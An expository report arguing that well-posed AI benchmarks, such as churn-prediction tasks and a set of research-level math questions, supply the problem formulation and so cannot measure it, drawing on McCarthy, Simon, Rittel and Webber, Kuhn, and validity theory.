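# Problem formulation: why well-posed benchmarks miss it, and how it could be measured

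## What a benchmark item settles before the test begins

Problem formulation is turning an unclear situation into a problem that someone can work on. Its three parts are framing the question, choosing that question over others, and defining what would count as success. Psychologists who study creativity often call roughly the same activity "problem finding", and mathematicians often call it "problem posing".

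A benchmark is a standard set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. Writing each question takes a fair amount of problem formulation, and people disagree about whether a test made this way can measure that skill in the system that takes it. To make progress on that disagreement, it helps to look closely at what a question's writer decides.

Suppose the manager of an online shop is worried about falling sales but hasn't yet formed a question to answer. She asks a data scientist for help, and over a few meetings they turn her worry into a task for a machine-learning model, which must predict which customers will leave and is scored by accuracy.

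Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, studied translations of this kind during six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. They write that practitioners often start with an amorphous goal and have to turn it into a problem that a model can address by predicting some variable. For example, an employer wants to hire "good" salespeople. Since nobody can measure "good", the employer may settle for predicted sales figures, which changes the hiring problem. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, define problem formulation as mapping a high-level goal into a tractable computational problem. That covers the framing and much of the definition of success. Here the term also includes the earlier choice of whether the goal deserves the effort.

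### From falling sales to a prediction task

The first decision is about why sales fell. Sales can fall because regular customers leave, because they stay and spend less, because fewer new customers arrive, or because the warehouse ran out of popular items. "Predict which customers will leave" commits the shop to the first explanation. That may be the right guess, but the task doesn't mention the other explanations.

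Even if customers are leaving, predicting which ones will go may be the wrong goal. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) points out that a business wants to reduce churn (the loss of customers), and that the people most likely to leave are not always the ones it can keep. Some will leave whatever the business does. Others had half forgotten their subscription, and a call from the retention team prompts them to cancel. A manager trying to reduce churn would therefore ask which customers an offer would persuade to stay, and answering that requires different data.

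The task's designers also decide whether to include everyone who ever bought something. The churn task in *4DBInfer* (2024), a toolkit for testing prediction methods on databases, covers only active users, meaning those who wrote at least ten reviews in the two years before the prediction date. This is sensible for studying loyal customers, but if the shop's problem is that first-time buyers never come back, it excludes the people the manager needs to know about.

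Shoppers also don't announce that they are leaving, so someone has to decide what counts as leaving and how long to wait before declaring it. Three published tasks share the name "churn" but define it very differently. In *Relational Deep Learning* (2023), an Amazon customer has churned after buying nothing for two years. RelBench, a later benchmark, uses a one-week horizon for customers of the clothing chain H&M. Its Amazon task uses a three-month horizon and counts reviews instead of purchases, so a customer who buys books every week but never reviews them has churned.

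Even choosing accuracy as the metric takes thought, because a useless model can be as accurate as a useful one. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers, of whom 500 will leave. A model that predicts that nobody will leave is right about 9,500 of them, so it is 95% accurate but useless. A second model flags 400 customers, of whom 200 do leave. It makes 500 mistakes (200 false alarms and 300 missed leavers), so it is also 95% accurate, but it gives the manager 200 real leavers to telephone.

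In the corporate churn project that *Trust in Data Science* (2020) studied, "accuracy" instead meant the share of flagged customers who later cancelled. By that definition, the second model scores 50%, and the first has no score because it flagged nobody. *RelBench* (Robinson, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) uses a third measure, AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen customer who leaves above a randomly chosen one who stays. Random guessing scores 50%. On the Amazon churn task, the paper's neural network reached about 70% and a standard baseline about 52%. Which measure suits the shop depends on what a wasted phone call costs compared with a lost customer, which only the shop knows.

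Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they moved back and forth between the goal and the data they had, rather than making these decisions in order. The interviewees wanted a target that was a valid stand-in for what they cared about, but also simple, predictable, portable to other settings and affordable. When a candidate failed one of these criteria, they often replaced it and sometimes gave up the project. So a finished task may use a particular target partly because it was easy to predict.

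The end result is a table, whose columns *RelBench v2* (Gu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes as an entity (here the customer), a "seed time" (the date of the prediction, after which the model may use no data), and a target label (1 for left, 0 for stayed). For forecasting tasks such as churn, the label comes from a database query, so someone had to define leaving in code. The system being tested gets the database and the finished definition, but none of the decisions behind them about rival causes, which customers to leave out, and which horizon and measure to use. Even in *RelAgent* (2026), where language models act as data scientists, they start from a ready-made definition such as "no transactions in the next week".

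### Why the author wants one checkable answer

A benchmark item is one unit of a test, consisting of a prompt, any supplied resources, and a scoring rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, similarly defines a task as "a single test with defined inputs and success criteria".

To apply the scoring rule, the tester usually needs a ground truth, the reference answer or outcome used to score a response. For the churn task, it is the shop's record of who bought nothing in the following months. A ground truth can be inaccurate. Passi and Barocas give the example of police data, where arrests often stand in for crimes. If the test labels contain the same error as the training labels, a model can score well by reproducing the error, and the score would not reveal the problem.

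When there is no ground truth, a judge has to read the response and decide how good it is. The judge may be a person or another model. If the manager had simply asked an AI system why sales are falling and what to do about it, every reply would need a judge.

Benchmark designers have good reasons to avoid this. RelBench's Amazon churn task has 351,885 test rows, and a program can score them all in moments, using the same rule for every system. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an AI measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, gives scale and consistency as the main attractions of automatic scoring. It also lists comparability and cost control among the principles for designing a test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, adds that automated benchmarks are particularly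 useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but warns that they cannot serve every purpose.

Anthropic's guide compares three ways to score answers. Scoring by program is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer that comes in an unexpected form. A language model can mark free text, but its marks vary from run to run and need calibrating against human marks. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. These trade-offs help explain why Anthropic's developer documentation recommends writing questions that a machine can grade, and preferring many of them with a slightly weaker signal to a few that people grade by hand.

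A single checkable answer also requires an unambiguous question. According to the same guide, a good task is one where two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a response, and where the task description makes clear everything the grader checks. In the guide's example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular folder, so a system can fail even if its script is correct. When a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the guide advises suspecting the task first. By this standard, "sales are falling" is a badly written item, and a conscientious author would keep revising it until it looked like the churn task.

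NAAIMES notes that once evaluators decide to automate scoring, they face pressure to test abilities that a machine can score easily, as proxies for the ability they want to measure.

### The Leipzig rules

Mathematics is a clearer case than shopping, because its questions can have exactly one right answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions in April and May 2026, most of them at a three-day workshop. The organisers required each question to have a unique, well-defined and unguessable answer. It could be a number, a polynomial or a formula, but not a proof or a list of necessary or sufficient conditions. "Unguessable" meant roughly that a reader with several guesses, and no working, should have no realistic chance of hitting the answer. This rule makes sense because only the final answer counts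 towards the score, so a lucky guess would score the same as a real solution.

Five current models attempted each question on submission, and the contributor could proceed only if at most three answered correctly. The difficulty could not come from computation alone or from a trap, such as using the letter π for something other than the number. The solution also could not depend on unpublished work. Stump and colleagues say this last rule was a notable constraint, and that many contributors would have preferred to ask about their current research.

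One question produced by this process asks how many orderings of the numbers 1 to 20 have exactly 30 inversions (pairs in which the larger number comes first) and avoid two given patterns of four entries. Someone had already chosen the patterns, the length and the number of inversions, and had decided that the count was worth knowing, so a model taking the test only has to find it.

Two language models compared each answer with the contributor's. The organisers call them "LLM judges", but checking for a match is much easier than judging in the sense above. The contributors' answers also needed checking. After the workshop, an AI-assisted review led to twelve questions being revised and three removed. In the later rounds the authors corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answer a model had given.

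Questions in this form let the benchmark track progress closely. In May the best model solved 44 of the 100 questions in a single attempt. In September the best model solved 91, this time with web search and code execution switched on. By then, there was only one question that no model had solved in any round.

### Who gets which kind of task

Workplaces also separate solving a problem from choosing it, usually by seniority. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) described this division among the company's own staff. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced staff receive a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior staff decide which problems deserve work, including what the team should build next quarter.

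The shop has a similar ladder. A junior analyst repairs the churn report when it breaks. A more experienced one is told to "find out who is about to leave" and chooses the method. Someone above them decided that the shop should study departing customers rather than prices or stock. The churn item and the Leipzig questions belong near the middle of this ladder because they set the goal and the measure but leave the method open.

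Anthropic's assessment of its own models uses the same ladder. The company reports that Claude can take an underspecified engineering problem and work out how to solve it, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, compared with roughly 26% half a year earlier. These are a company's figures about its own product, and another Claude model judged the results. In the example from this tier, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer pointed Claude at the incident with very little explanation. Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours. The task was hard and Claude had to work out where to look, but it was already clear that the crash was worth fixing.

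A research project that Anthropic published in April 2026 gave AI agents more of the research to do. It tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured against the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers, as the share of that gap recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, though the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had already chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

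## Well-structured, ill-structured and wicked problems

Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to say what a problem must have before a person or a machine can start solving it. Their terms sound alike but mean different things. In this report, a well-posed task is one where someone has fixed the question, the permitted means and the test of success before work starts, as in the churn task. In an ill-structured problem, the goal, the permitted moves or the test of success is partly undefined at the start, as when the shop manager knew only that sales were falling.

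### A test for proposed answers

The simplest definition of a well-defined problem comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956) calls a problem well defined if there is a test that confirms any correct solution in a finite number of steps. If a proposed solution is wrong, the test may reject it or run forever.

A Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any such test. This let McCarthy describe solving a problem as running a function backwards. Let *f* be the function that the machine computes and *r* the output that counts as success. The solver has to find an input *g* such that *f*(*g*) = *r*. For example, if *f* multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and *r* is 391, the solver has to search for 17 and 23 but can check them with one multiplication.

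A solver can approach any problem of this kind by trying all possible inputs, switching between them so that a calculation that never ends doesn't block the others. This finds a solution if there is one, but otherwise it never stops. It is also hopelessly slow, and McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay. So a well-defined problem may have no solution, or may be impossible to solve in practice.

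McCarthy and three colleagues used nearly the same definition in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave the field its name. But in the 1956 paper McCarthy also said that some worthwhile problems are not well defined. Sometimes people have a more or less satisfactory answer but can't tell in a reasonable time whether they could find a better one. If the shop offers a discount and wins back some customers, the manager still doesn't know whether another plan would have worked better.

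### Simon's architect

Herbert Simon, who worked on both human psychology and early AI, asked for much more than a test. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six characteristics and called a problem well structured to the extent that it has them. In plainer words, they are:

1. There is a definite criterion for judging any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
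2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might pass through or consider on the way.
3. The solver can represent the possible moves, including moves that it considers but that turn out to be illegal.
4. The solver can represent everything it might learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting in the outside world, the solver's picture of how that world behaves is completely accurate.
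6. All of this takes only a practical amount of computation and search.

McCarthy's test is close to the first characteristic. The other five are so demanding that even proving a theorem in formal logic may not meet them all. This problem has the first characteristic because a program can check a finished proof. But a solver may borrow an idea from the proof of a similar theorem, or reason about the logic from outside it. If it can use resources that nobody listed in advance, the problem lacks the fourth characteristic. Simon thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a solver.

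Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is an architect designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family, the number of rooms and a budget, which leaves most of the design undecided. There is no definite test for a good house, and nobody could list in advance every structure and material the architect might consider. Simon includes ice and camel hides among the possible materials. He excludes an architect who takes a standard design off the shelf, so the same request can be ill structured for one architect but not for another.

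The architect starts by breaking the house into parts. Thinking about the structure brings the utilities to mind, and then the heating. The architect can then look up what the heating must do, such as keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. Designing heating that meets this requirement is a fairly well-structured problem. Solving it may reveal new requirements that change the next problem. Simon describes the whole design as well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

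An architect who works this way may forget the reason for an earlier decision and undo it later, or never think of an important requirement. The order of work also affects the result, since an architect who starts with the façade will design a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments took part, and each had a fairly clear job, but the process as a whole had none of the six characteristics.

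Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, because solvers supply structure as they work. He also concluded that AI would need no new kind of process to handle ill-structured problems, because a program could alternate between solving a small, clear problem and retrieving information from memory that changes the problem.

Simon knew that some people drew a different lesson, that the "real" problem solving happens while someone gives a problem its structure. He and his collaborator Allen Newell replied that if this were true, a person given several tasks of the same type would find only the first one difficult, because the structure would carry over to the rest. This is a good argument against the view that solving a structured problem is trivial, but it doesn't show that structuring is a small part of the work. Simon himself granted that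 much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring.

### Problems with no definitive formulation

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about social policy. It argued that science had developed to deal with "tame" problems, while policy problems are "wicked", in the sense that they resist solution, not that they are evil.

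They gave ten properties of wicked problems. Some resemble gaps in Simon's list. There is no final test of a solution and no complete list of possible solutions or permitted steps. Planners also have no rule for when to stop, and answers are better or worse rather than true or false. Others concern the stakes. Each attempt has lasting consequences, so planners can't learn by harmless trial and error, and they are answerable for the results. Each problem is also essentially unique and may be a symptom of another.

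The most important property of wicked problems for problem formulation is that they have no definitive formulation. People can explain the same trouble in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the kind of remedy they look for. But they also need some idea of a remedy before they know which facts belong in the description. For Rittel and Webber, formulating a wicked problem therefore *is* the problem. A planner can't finish the formulation first and then hand it to a solver.

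Simon's architect also works out the problem and the solution together, but has a client who can accept or reject the finished house, even if the client could not describe a good one in advance. A city plan has to serve many people who want incompatible things. Rittel and Webber held that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so no one's acceptance would settle whether the plan is good.

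Both claims can therefore be true. Simon explains how someone can begin work on a vague problem, and his explanation applies to city planners as well as architects. Rittel and Webber deny that the planner's formulation is the correct one, and Simon's account doesn't show that it is. An ill-structured problem is wicked if people would still disagree about what the problem is after the planner had supplied all the missing structure.

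It is less clear whether wickedness belongs to the problems themselves. In *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, Pesch and Vermaas trace the dilemmas to how institutions currently make decisions. They argue that better administrative methods won't resolve wicked problems, and that planners should treat public opposition as a chance to learn. If they are right, a city could make a problem less wicked by changing who helps formulate it.

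### Puzzles that need not matter

McCarthy, Simon, and Rittel and Webber all left open whether a problem is worth working on. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) took up that question by comparing everyday scientific research to puzzle solving. For Kuhn, a puzzle must have an assured solution and rules that limit both the acceptable solutions and the steps towards them.

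Kuhn illustrated the rules with a jigsaw. A child or an artist could scatter the pieces on a plain background and make a picture, perhaps a better one than on the box. But this would not solve the jigsaw, because a solution has to use all the pieces, plain sides down, and interlock them without leaving holes. To show why a solution must be assured, Kuhn imagined a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. It probably can't be completed, so it can't test anyone's skill.

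Kuhn's list does not include importance. He wrote that pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, largely because they may have no solution. Scientists in an established field share a paradigm, a body of accepted theories, methods and model results, which helps them choose problems they can assume are solvable. Kuhn thought this was one reason science seems to progress so quickly, but that it could also cut scientists off from socially important problems that don't fit the form of a puzzle.

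The Leipzig benchmark questions, which each had a unique answer, are puzzles in this sense. A question can meet the organisers' rules without being worth a mathematician's time.

Kuhn also described a case in which scientists nearly swapped one problem for another. For much of the eighteenth century, they failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances. In Kuhn's view, this would have defined a new puzzle instead of solving the old one. In 1750 someone derived the motion with Newton's law unchanged.

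### A chess position, a conjecture and a housing shortage

A chess diagram captioned "White to move and mate in two" is a well-defined problem in McCarthy's sense, because a program can check a proposed first move by trying every reply Black could make. It is also a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because the composer made sure a solution exists.

In the middle of a real chess game, by contrast, a best move exists in principle, but calculating far enough ahead to find it is usually impractical. A program instead picks the move that scores highest on an approximate measure of who is ahead, and Simon pointed out that this may not be the move that wins. Chess programs have long played better than people, but they still rely on such estimates in most positions. Simon added that a player redefines the problem throughout the game as the opponent makes unexpected moves. This is a limited kind of problem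 formulation, since players don't have to decide what counts as winning.

The Goldbach conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 28 is 5 plus 23. More than two centuries of work has produced neither a proof nor a counterexample, yet mathematicians have known all along what would settle the question. A program can check a formal proof line by line. It can also check a supposed counterexample by subtracting each smaller prime in turn and testing whether the remainder is prime.

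The conjecture is therefore unsolved but fully formulated. Someone has already posed the question, generations of mathematicians have judged it worth the effort, and the standard of proof defines success. Anyone trying to prove it would still have to decide which smaller results to aim for first, which could take great ingenuity. In Simon's terms, the search for a proof may be ill structured even though the conjecture is clear.

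A city's housing shortage is much harder to formulate. Officials might define it as too few homes for the number of households, as rents that take too much of people's income, or as people sleeping on the street. The first definition suggests building, while the second and third might suggest rent subsidies and hostels with medical care, respectively. Homeowners and tenants may also disagree about whether falling house prices would be a success or a failure. The city also can't build a housing estate as an experiment and then undo its effects.

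Officials can still do what Simon's architect does. They might set a target of 10,000 new homes in five years and divide the work into sites, permits and finance. Each part is then a manageable problem, and anyone can check whether the city reached the target. But if people on the waiting list can't afford the new homes, some residents will say that the city solved the wrong problem, and reaching the target doesn't settle whether they are right.

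### Choosing questions that nobody has answered

A question can be fully formulated and still unsolved, so a benchmark of unsolved questions doesn't necessarily test formulation. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, *UQ*, from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They wanted questions that were both difficult and realistic. Exam questions can be difficult, but the people who write them already know the answers, whereas people post on Stack Exchange because they want to find something out.

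The team began with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites and used simple rules to cut these to 33,916. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers, and have enough views and votes, with thresholds that varied by site.

Language models then did a second round of filtering. One model tried to answer each question, and another used that attempt to help check whether the question was well defined, solvable in principle, and objective, meaning that it had a verifiable true answer. The second model ran each check three times, and a question had to pass every time. The question also had to look difficult, with average estimates of no more than 40% that the attempted answer was correct and no more than 70% that experts could solve it. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose 500.

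These filters suit the benchmark's purpose, but they select for questions that are already fully formulated. The person who posted each question had already chosen and framed it, and the votes showed that others cared about the answer. The check for objectivity then removed questions with no agreed standard of success. "Why are my sales falling, and what should I do?" would probably fail this check, as would most questions about a housing shortage.

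*UQ* (2025) also shows that a missing ground truth is different from a missing success criterion, the rule for deciding whether a problem has been solved. Nobody had an answer key for the 500 questions, so Nie and colleagues used language models to reject answers that looked wrong and asked people to check the rest. The best model's answers passed the automatic checks on only 15% of the questions. The checks could be mistaken, but each answer was still supposed to be either right or wrong.

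### The right answer to the wrong problem

A solver who accepts someone else's formulation can make what statisticians call an error of the third kind. In statistical testing, an error of the first kind is a false alarm and an error of the second kind is a miss. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, defined the third kind as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He thought that nearly all consultants had made one, usually because they and their clients hadn't talked enough.

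In one of his examples, an engineer studying corrosion wanted to estimate the average and spread of some particle sizes. He brought a statistician a list of 19 sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7, and explained that his method couldn't detect anything smaller. He was willing to assume that the sizes followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). The statistician was busy, so he handed over a paper on estimating a normal distribution when part of it can't be observed, which correctly answered the question as the engineer had asked it.

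When the engineer tried the method, one of his results fell far outside the range of the paper's table. He went back, and a longer conversation revealed that the 19 numbers weren't a sample of particles. The engineer had let the particles settle in a liquid. Each measurement time determined a diameter, and he measured the percentage of particles larger than that diameter. The 19 numbers were these diameters, which he had effectively chosen by deciding when to measure. The data were the percentages, and they needed a different method.

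The mistake was noticed only because the numbers happened not to fit the table. If someone had turned the engineer's request into a benchmark item, with the answer from the statistician's paper as ground truth, a system that applied the method correctly would have got full marks, and one that asked how the engineer had obtained the numbers would have got none.

Kimball put most of the responsibility on the consultant, whom he compared to a doctor who accidentally gives a patient arsenic instead of aspirin. David Hand made a broader complaint in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, arguing that many statisticians pursue mathematically convenient questions instead of working out what the researcher needs to know. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed faced a similar temptation when they replaced a target that was hard to predict.

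The management scholars Ian Mitroff and Tom Featheringham (1974) later described the error of the third kind as the probability of solving the wrong problem when one should have solved the right one. Estimating that probability requires knowing which problem was right. The engineer and the statistician could agree on this after talking, but homeowners and tenants might discuss a housing shortage for years without agreeing. Each group could then accuse the city of an error of the third kind, whatever the city did.

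Even when people agree on the right problem, it is sometimes sensible to solve an easier one. The statistician John Tukey wrote that an approximate answer to the right question is far better than an exact answer to the wrong one. Hand has said that he was never entirely convinced by this, and the shop example shows one reason for doubt. The manager wants to know which customers an offer would persuade to stay. But if she has too little data on past offers, her estimates may be little better than guesses, and she might keep more customers by phoning the ones the churn model flags.

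## The argument that a supplied task cannot measure formulation

The case against using well-posed benchmarks to test problem formulation rests on three premises:

1. Success in open-ended work depends on how well someone formulates the problem.
2. A well-posed item gives every test-taker the same finished formulation.
3. A score reveals differences in a skill only if the test lets that skill affect the outcome.

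If these are true, scores on well-posed items don't measure problem formulation. Suppose two AI systems take the churn task. If each had started with only the shop manager to talk to, one would have asked whether the warehouse was running out of stock, and the other would have immediately started predicting which customers would leave. The task gives both the same definition of churn and the same database, so this difference can't affect their scores.

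The conclusion would follow even without the premise about open-ended work, but that premise explains why the conclusion matters. It doesn't matter that a typing test fails to measure singing, because typists don't have to sing.

### What makes a score a measure of a skill

The premise about scores comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For example, a kitchen scale measures weight because a heavier bag of flour raises the reading.

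On this account, a test must do more than correlate with a skill to measure it. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure vocabulary. Similarly, solving scores might predict how well a system formulates problems without measuring that skill, if systems that are good at one tend to be good at the other.

Messick gives a more widely used account in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He describes two ways a test can misrepresent its construct, the ability it is meant to measure. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, the scores also depend on something outside the construct. A history exam written in difficult prose has the second fault, because poor readers get low marks even if they know the history. Messick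 thought every test has both faults to some degree.

If the construct is the ability to do open-ended work, a benchmark of well-posed items underrepresents it by leaving out formulation. But Messick also held that validity belongs to the interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. In September, the best model solved 91 of the 100 Leipzig questions. That score supports the conclusion that the model is good at answering research-level questions with a single checkable answer, but not that it is nearly ready to replace a research mathematician, whose job also includes formulating problems.

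Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory Trace Card*, found this kind of overreading in tests of social skills. Psychologists usually divide "theory of mind" into reasoning about what other people believe and understanding what they feel. In most tests for language models, the model reads a short story about a character with a false belief and has to predict what the character thinks. These tests cover only reasoning about beliefs, yet researchers have cited high scores as evidence of theory of mind in general. The paper proposes publishing each test with a card that lists the parts of the ability the test exercises. A card for the Leipzig benchmark would list solving, with a note that the mathematicians had already chosen the questions.

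### When a narrow test changes what people look for

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, makes the stronger claim that narrow tests can eventually lead researchers to forget what the tests leave out. Researchers first replace an ill-structured problem with a well-structured substitute that they can score. They assume that success on the substitute shows the wider ability, and developers then build systems that do well on it. Over time, people come to define the ability as whatever the test measures. By then, the test's assumptions determine which problems count, which solutions people can recognise, and what they accept as evidence of progress.

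Kalaitzidis also proposes a way to check a benchmark. The benchmark fails if a system that lacks the target ability can still pass, or if the results can't single out a system that has it. A program that could answer any mathematical question but never asked one would get full marks on the Leipzig questions, so the benchmark fails as a test of formulation.

The paper doesn't make that application itself. Its worked example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI systems that learn on their own. They suggested measuring how many attempts such a system needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language as well as a child does. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match people on both measures while learning in a completely different way.

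One worked example can't show how often a whole field falls into the trap. The objection to Dupoux's measures also applies only if we care *how* a system succeeds. Someone hiring a data scientist may not care how she works out what is wrong with the shop, as long as she gets it right. The three-premise argument needs only the weaker claim, which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also makes, that a model can do well on a tightly specified task without having the matching ability outside it.

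### Two systems that swap places

An invented example shows how much the omission could matter. System A produces an adequate formulation for 20% of the vague problems that people bring to it, and solves 90% of the problems it has formulated adequately. System B formulates better, at 50%, but solves only 60%. With 1,000 vague problems each, they would get these results:

| | System A | System B |
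|---|---|---|
| Adequate formulations | 200 | 500 |
| Problems then solved | 180 | 300 |
| Success in open-ended work | 18% | 30% |
| Score on a benchmark of solving | 90% | 60% |

A benchmark that supplies the formulations puts A ahead by 30 points, but in open-ended work B is ahead by 12.

Overall success is the formulation rate multiplied by the solving rate. B succeeds more often because it formulates problems adequately 2.5 times as often as A, while A's solving rate is only 1.5 times B's. If B's formulation rate fell to 30%, the two would tie at 18%.

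The benchmark could also mislead A's developers about what to improve. Raising A's solving rate from 90% to 100% would lift its overall success from 18% to 20%. Raising its formulation rate from 20% to 30% would lift overall success to 27%, but the benchmark score wouldn't change.

The multiplication treats every formulation as either adequate or worthless, although a churn model might help the shop a little even if churn wasn't the main problem. It also treats all adequate formulations as equally valuable, so a system could do well by always choosing a trivial one.

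The example also assumes, for simplicity, that each system solves the problems it formulates as often as it solves benchmark items. If B tends to formulate harder problems and solves only 30% of them, its overall success rate falls to 15%, below A's.

The calculation also assumes that formulation ends before solving begins. Simon's architect moves back and forth between the two, and Kimball's engineer discovered he had posed the wrong question only when his numbers didn't fit the table. A strong solver may notice such trouble sooner and go back to reformulate the problem, so skill at solving could raise the formulation rate.

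Finally, each system gets only one attempt. With ten independent attempts at each problem, and someone who could recognise a success, A would succeed at least once on about 86% of problems and B on about 97%. When attempts take few resources, repeating them can therefore make up for much of A's weakness. But a system that misunderstands a problem once will probably misunderstand it again, so real attempts are unlikely to be independent.

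### Does most progress need good formulation?

Anthropic makes the best-developed challenge to the premise about open-ended work in its June 2026 account of how AI speeds up AI development. It considers the objection that people still choose the problems and that this choice matters most, and replies that sudden insights rarely drive AI forward. Major new ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

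Claude is already good at this kind of work when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these as speedups of real training, since they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

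Anthropic then argues that progress would accelerate even if Claude never developed good research taste (judgement about which questions, experiments and directions are worth pursuing). Setting directions is less than 10% of the work. If people spend most of their time setting directions and Claude does the rest, each person can direct far more work.

This argument is compatible with success depending on formulation, because people would still supply the formulations. It shows that an AI system with poor taste can be extremely useful to people with good taste, but not how well the system would do without them, which someone would want to know before handing it a vague problem.

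The parts of a process that don't speed up also limit how much faster the whole can become, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If setting directions makes up 5% of the work and everything else becomes instantaneous, the whole process becomes only 20 times faster. Anthropic acknowledges this limit and has encountered it. Human code review has become a bottleneck, and the company's staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

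Experiments in AI use expensive computing power, which makes it more important to choose well between ideas. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports that models struggle to decide which directions to prioritise and which early findings deserve a larger experiment. It argues that when computing power is limited, these choices matter more than improving individual experiments.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a more demanding possibility, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. They list lack of taste as one reason human labour could become a bottleneck. By their estimate, self-sustaining acceleration requires each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation puts the actual gain per point at about 9% since coding agents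 arrived, though it has been increasing. The calculation doesn't separate taste from other bottlenecks, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from poor formulation.

Anthropic's argument also depends on failures in its own field identifying the next problem. When a training run crashes, everyone agrees that the crash needs fixing. The shop manager can see from falling sales that something is wrong but not what to fix, and a city's residents may not even agree on what has gone wrong with housing. The incremental route is less promising where failures don't identify the problem.

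In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe a failure they call "frame lock-in", in which a system can check its results honestly and keep getting better at a task that has stopped being worth doing. Its scores would not show this, because they measure progress on the task.

Anthropic suggests that research taste may improve like other AI abilities. It asked Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour during an investigation. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the person had chosen badly at these moments. In 127 other cases, where the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In both sets,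 someone had already decided what to investigate.

### How much formulation a hard item lets back in

One objection to the premise that a well-posed item fixes the formulation is that solving a hard problem usually means inventing easier ones along the way. George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, a classic guide to mathematical problem solving, advises a reader who is stuck to look for a related problem, a more specific one, or a part of the original that can be solved first.

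To solve the Leipzig question about orderings of the numbers 1 to 20 with exactly 30 inversions, a solver might first count the orderings of four or five numbers, look for a pattern, and then ask whether each count follows from the previous ones. The solver has to frame these smaller questions, which are not in the item, and choose which to try. A good choice can make the difference between a right answer and none, so by the standard of Borsboom and his co-authors, the score does respond to some skill in formulation.

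However, the contributor has set the purpose of these smaller problems. A subproblem is good if it leads to the required number, and the solver never has to ask whether that number is worth knowing. The score also can't distinguish an elegant subproblem from a long calculation that reaches the same answer. The premise therefore needs qualifying, because a well-posed item fixes the formulation of the main problem, but a hard one leaves the solver to formulate the steps towards solving it.

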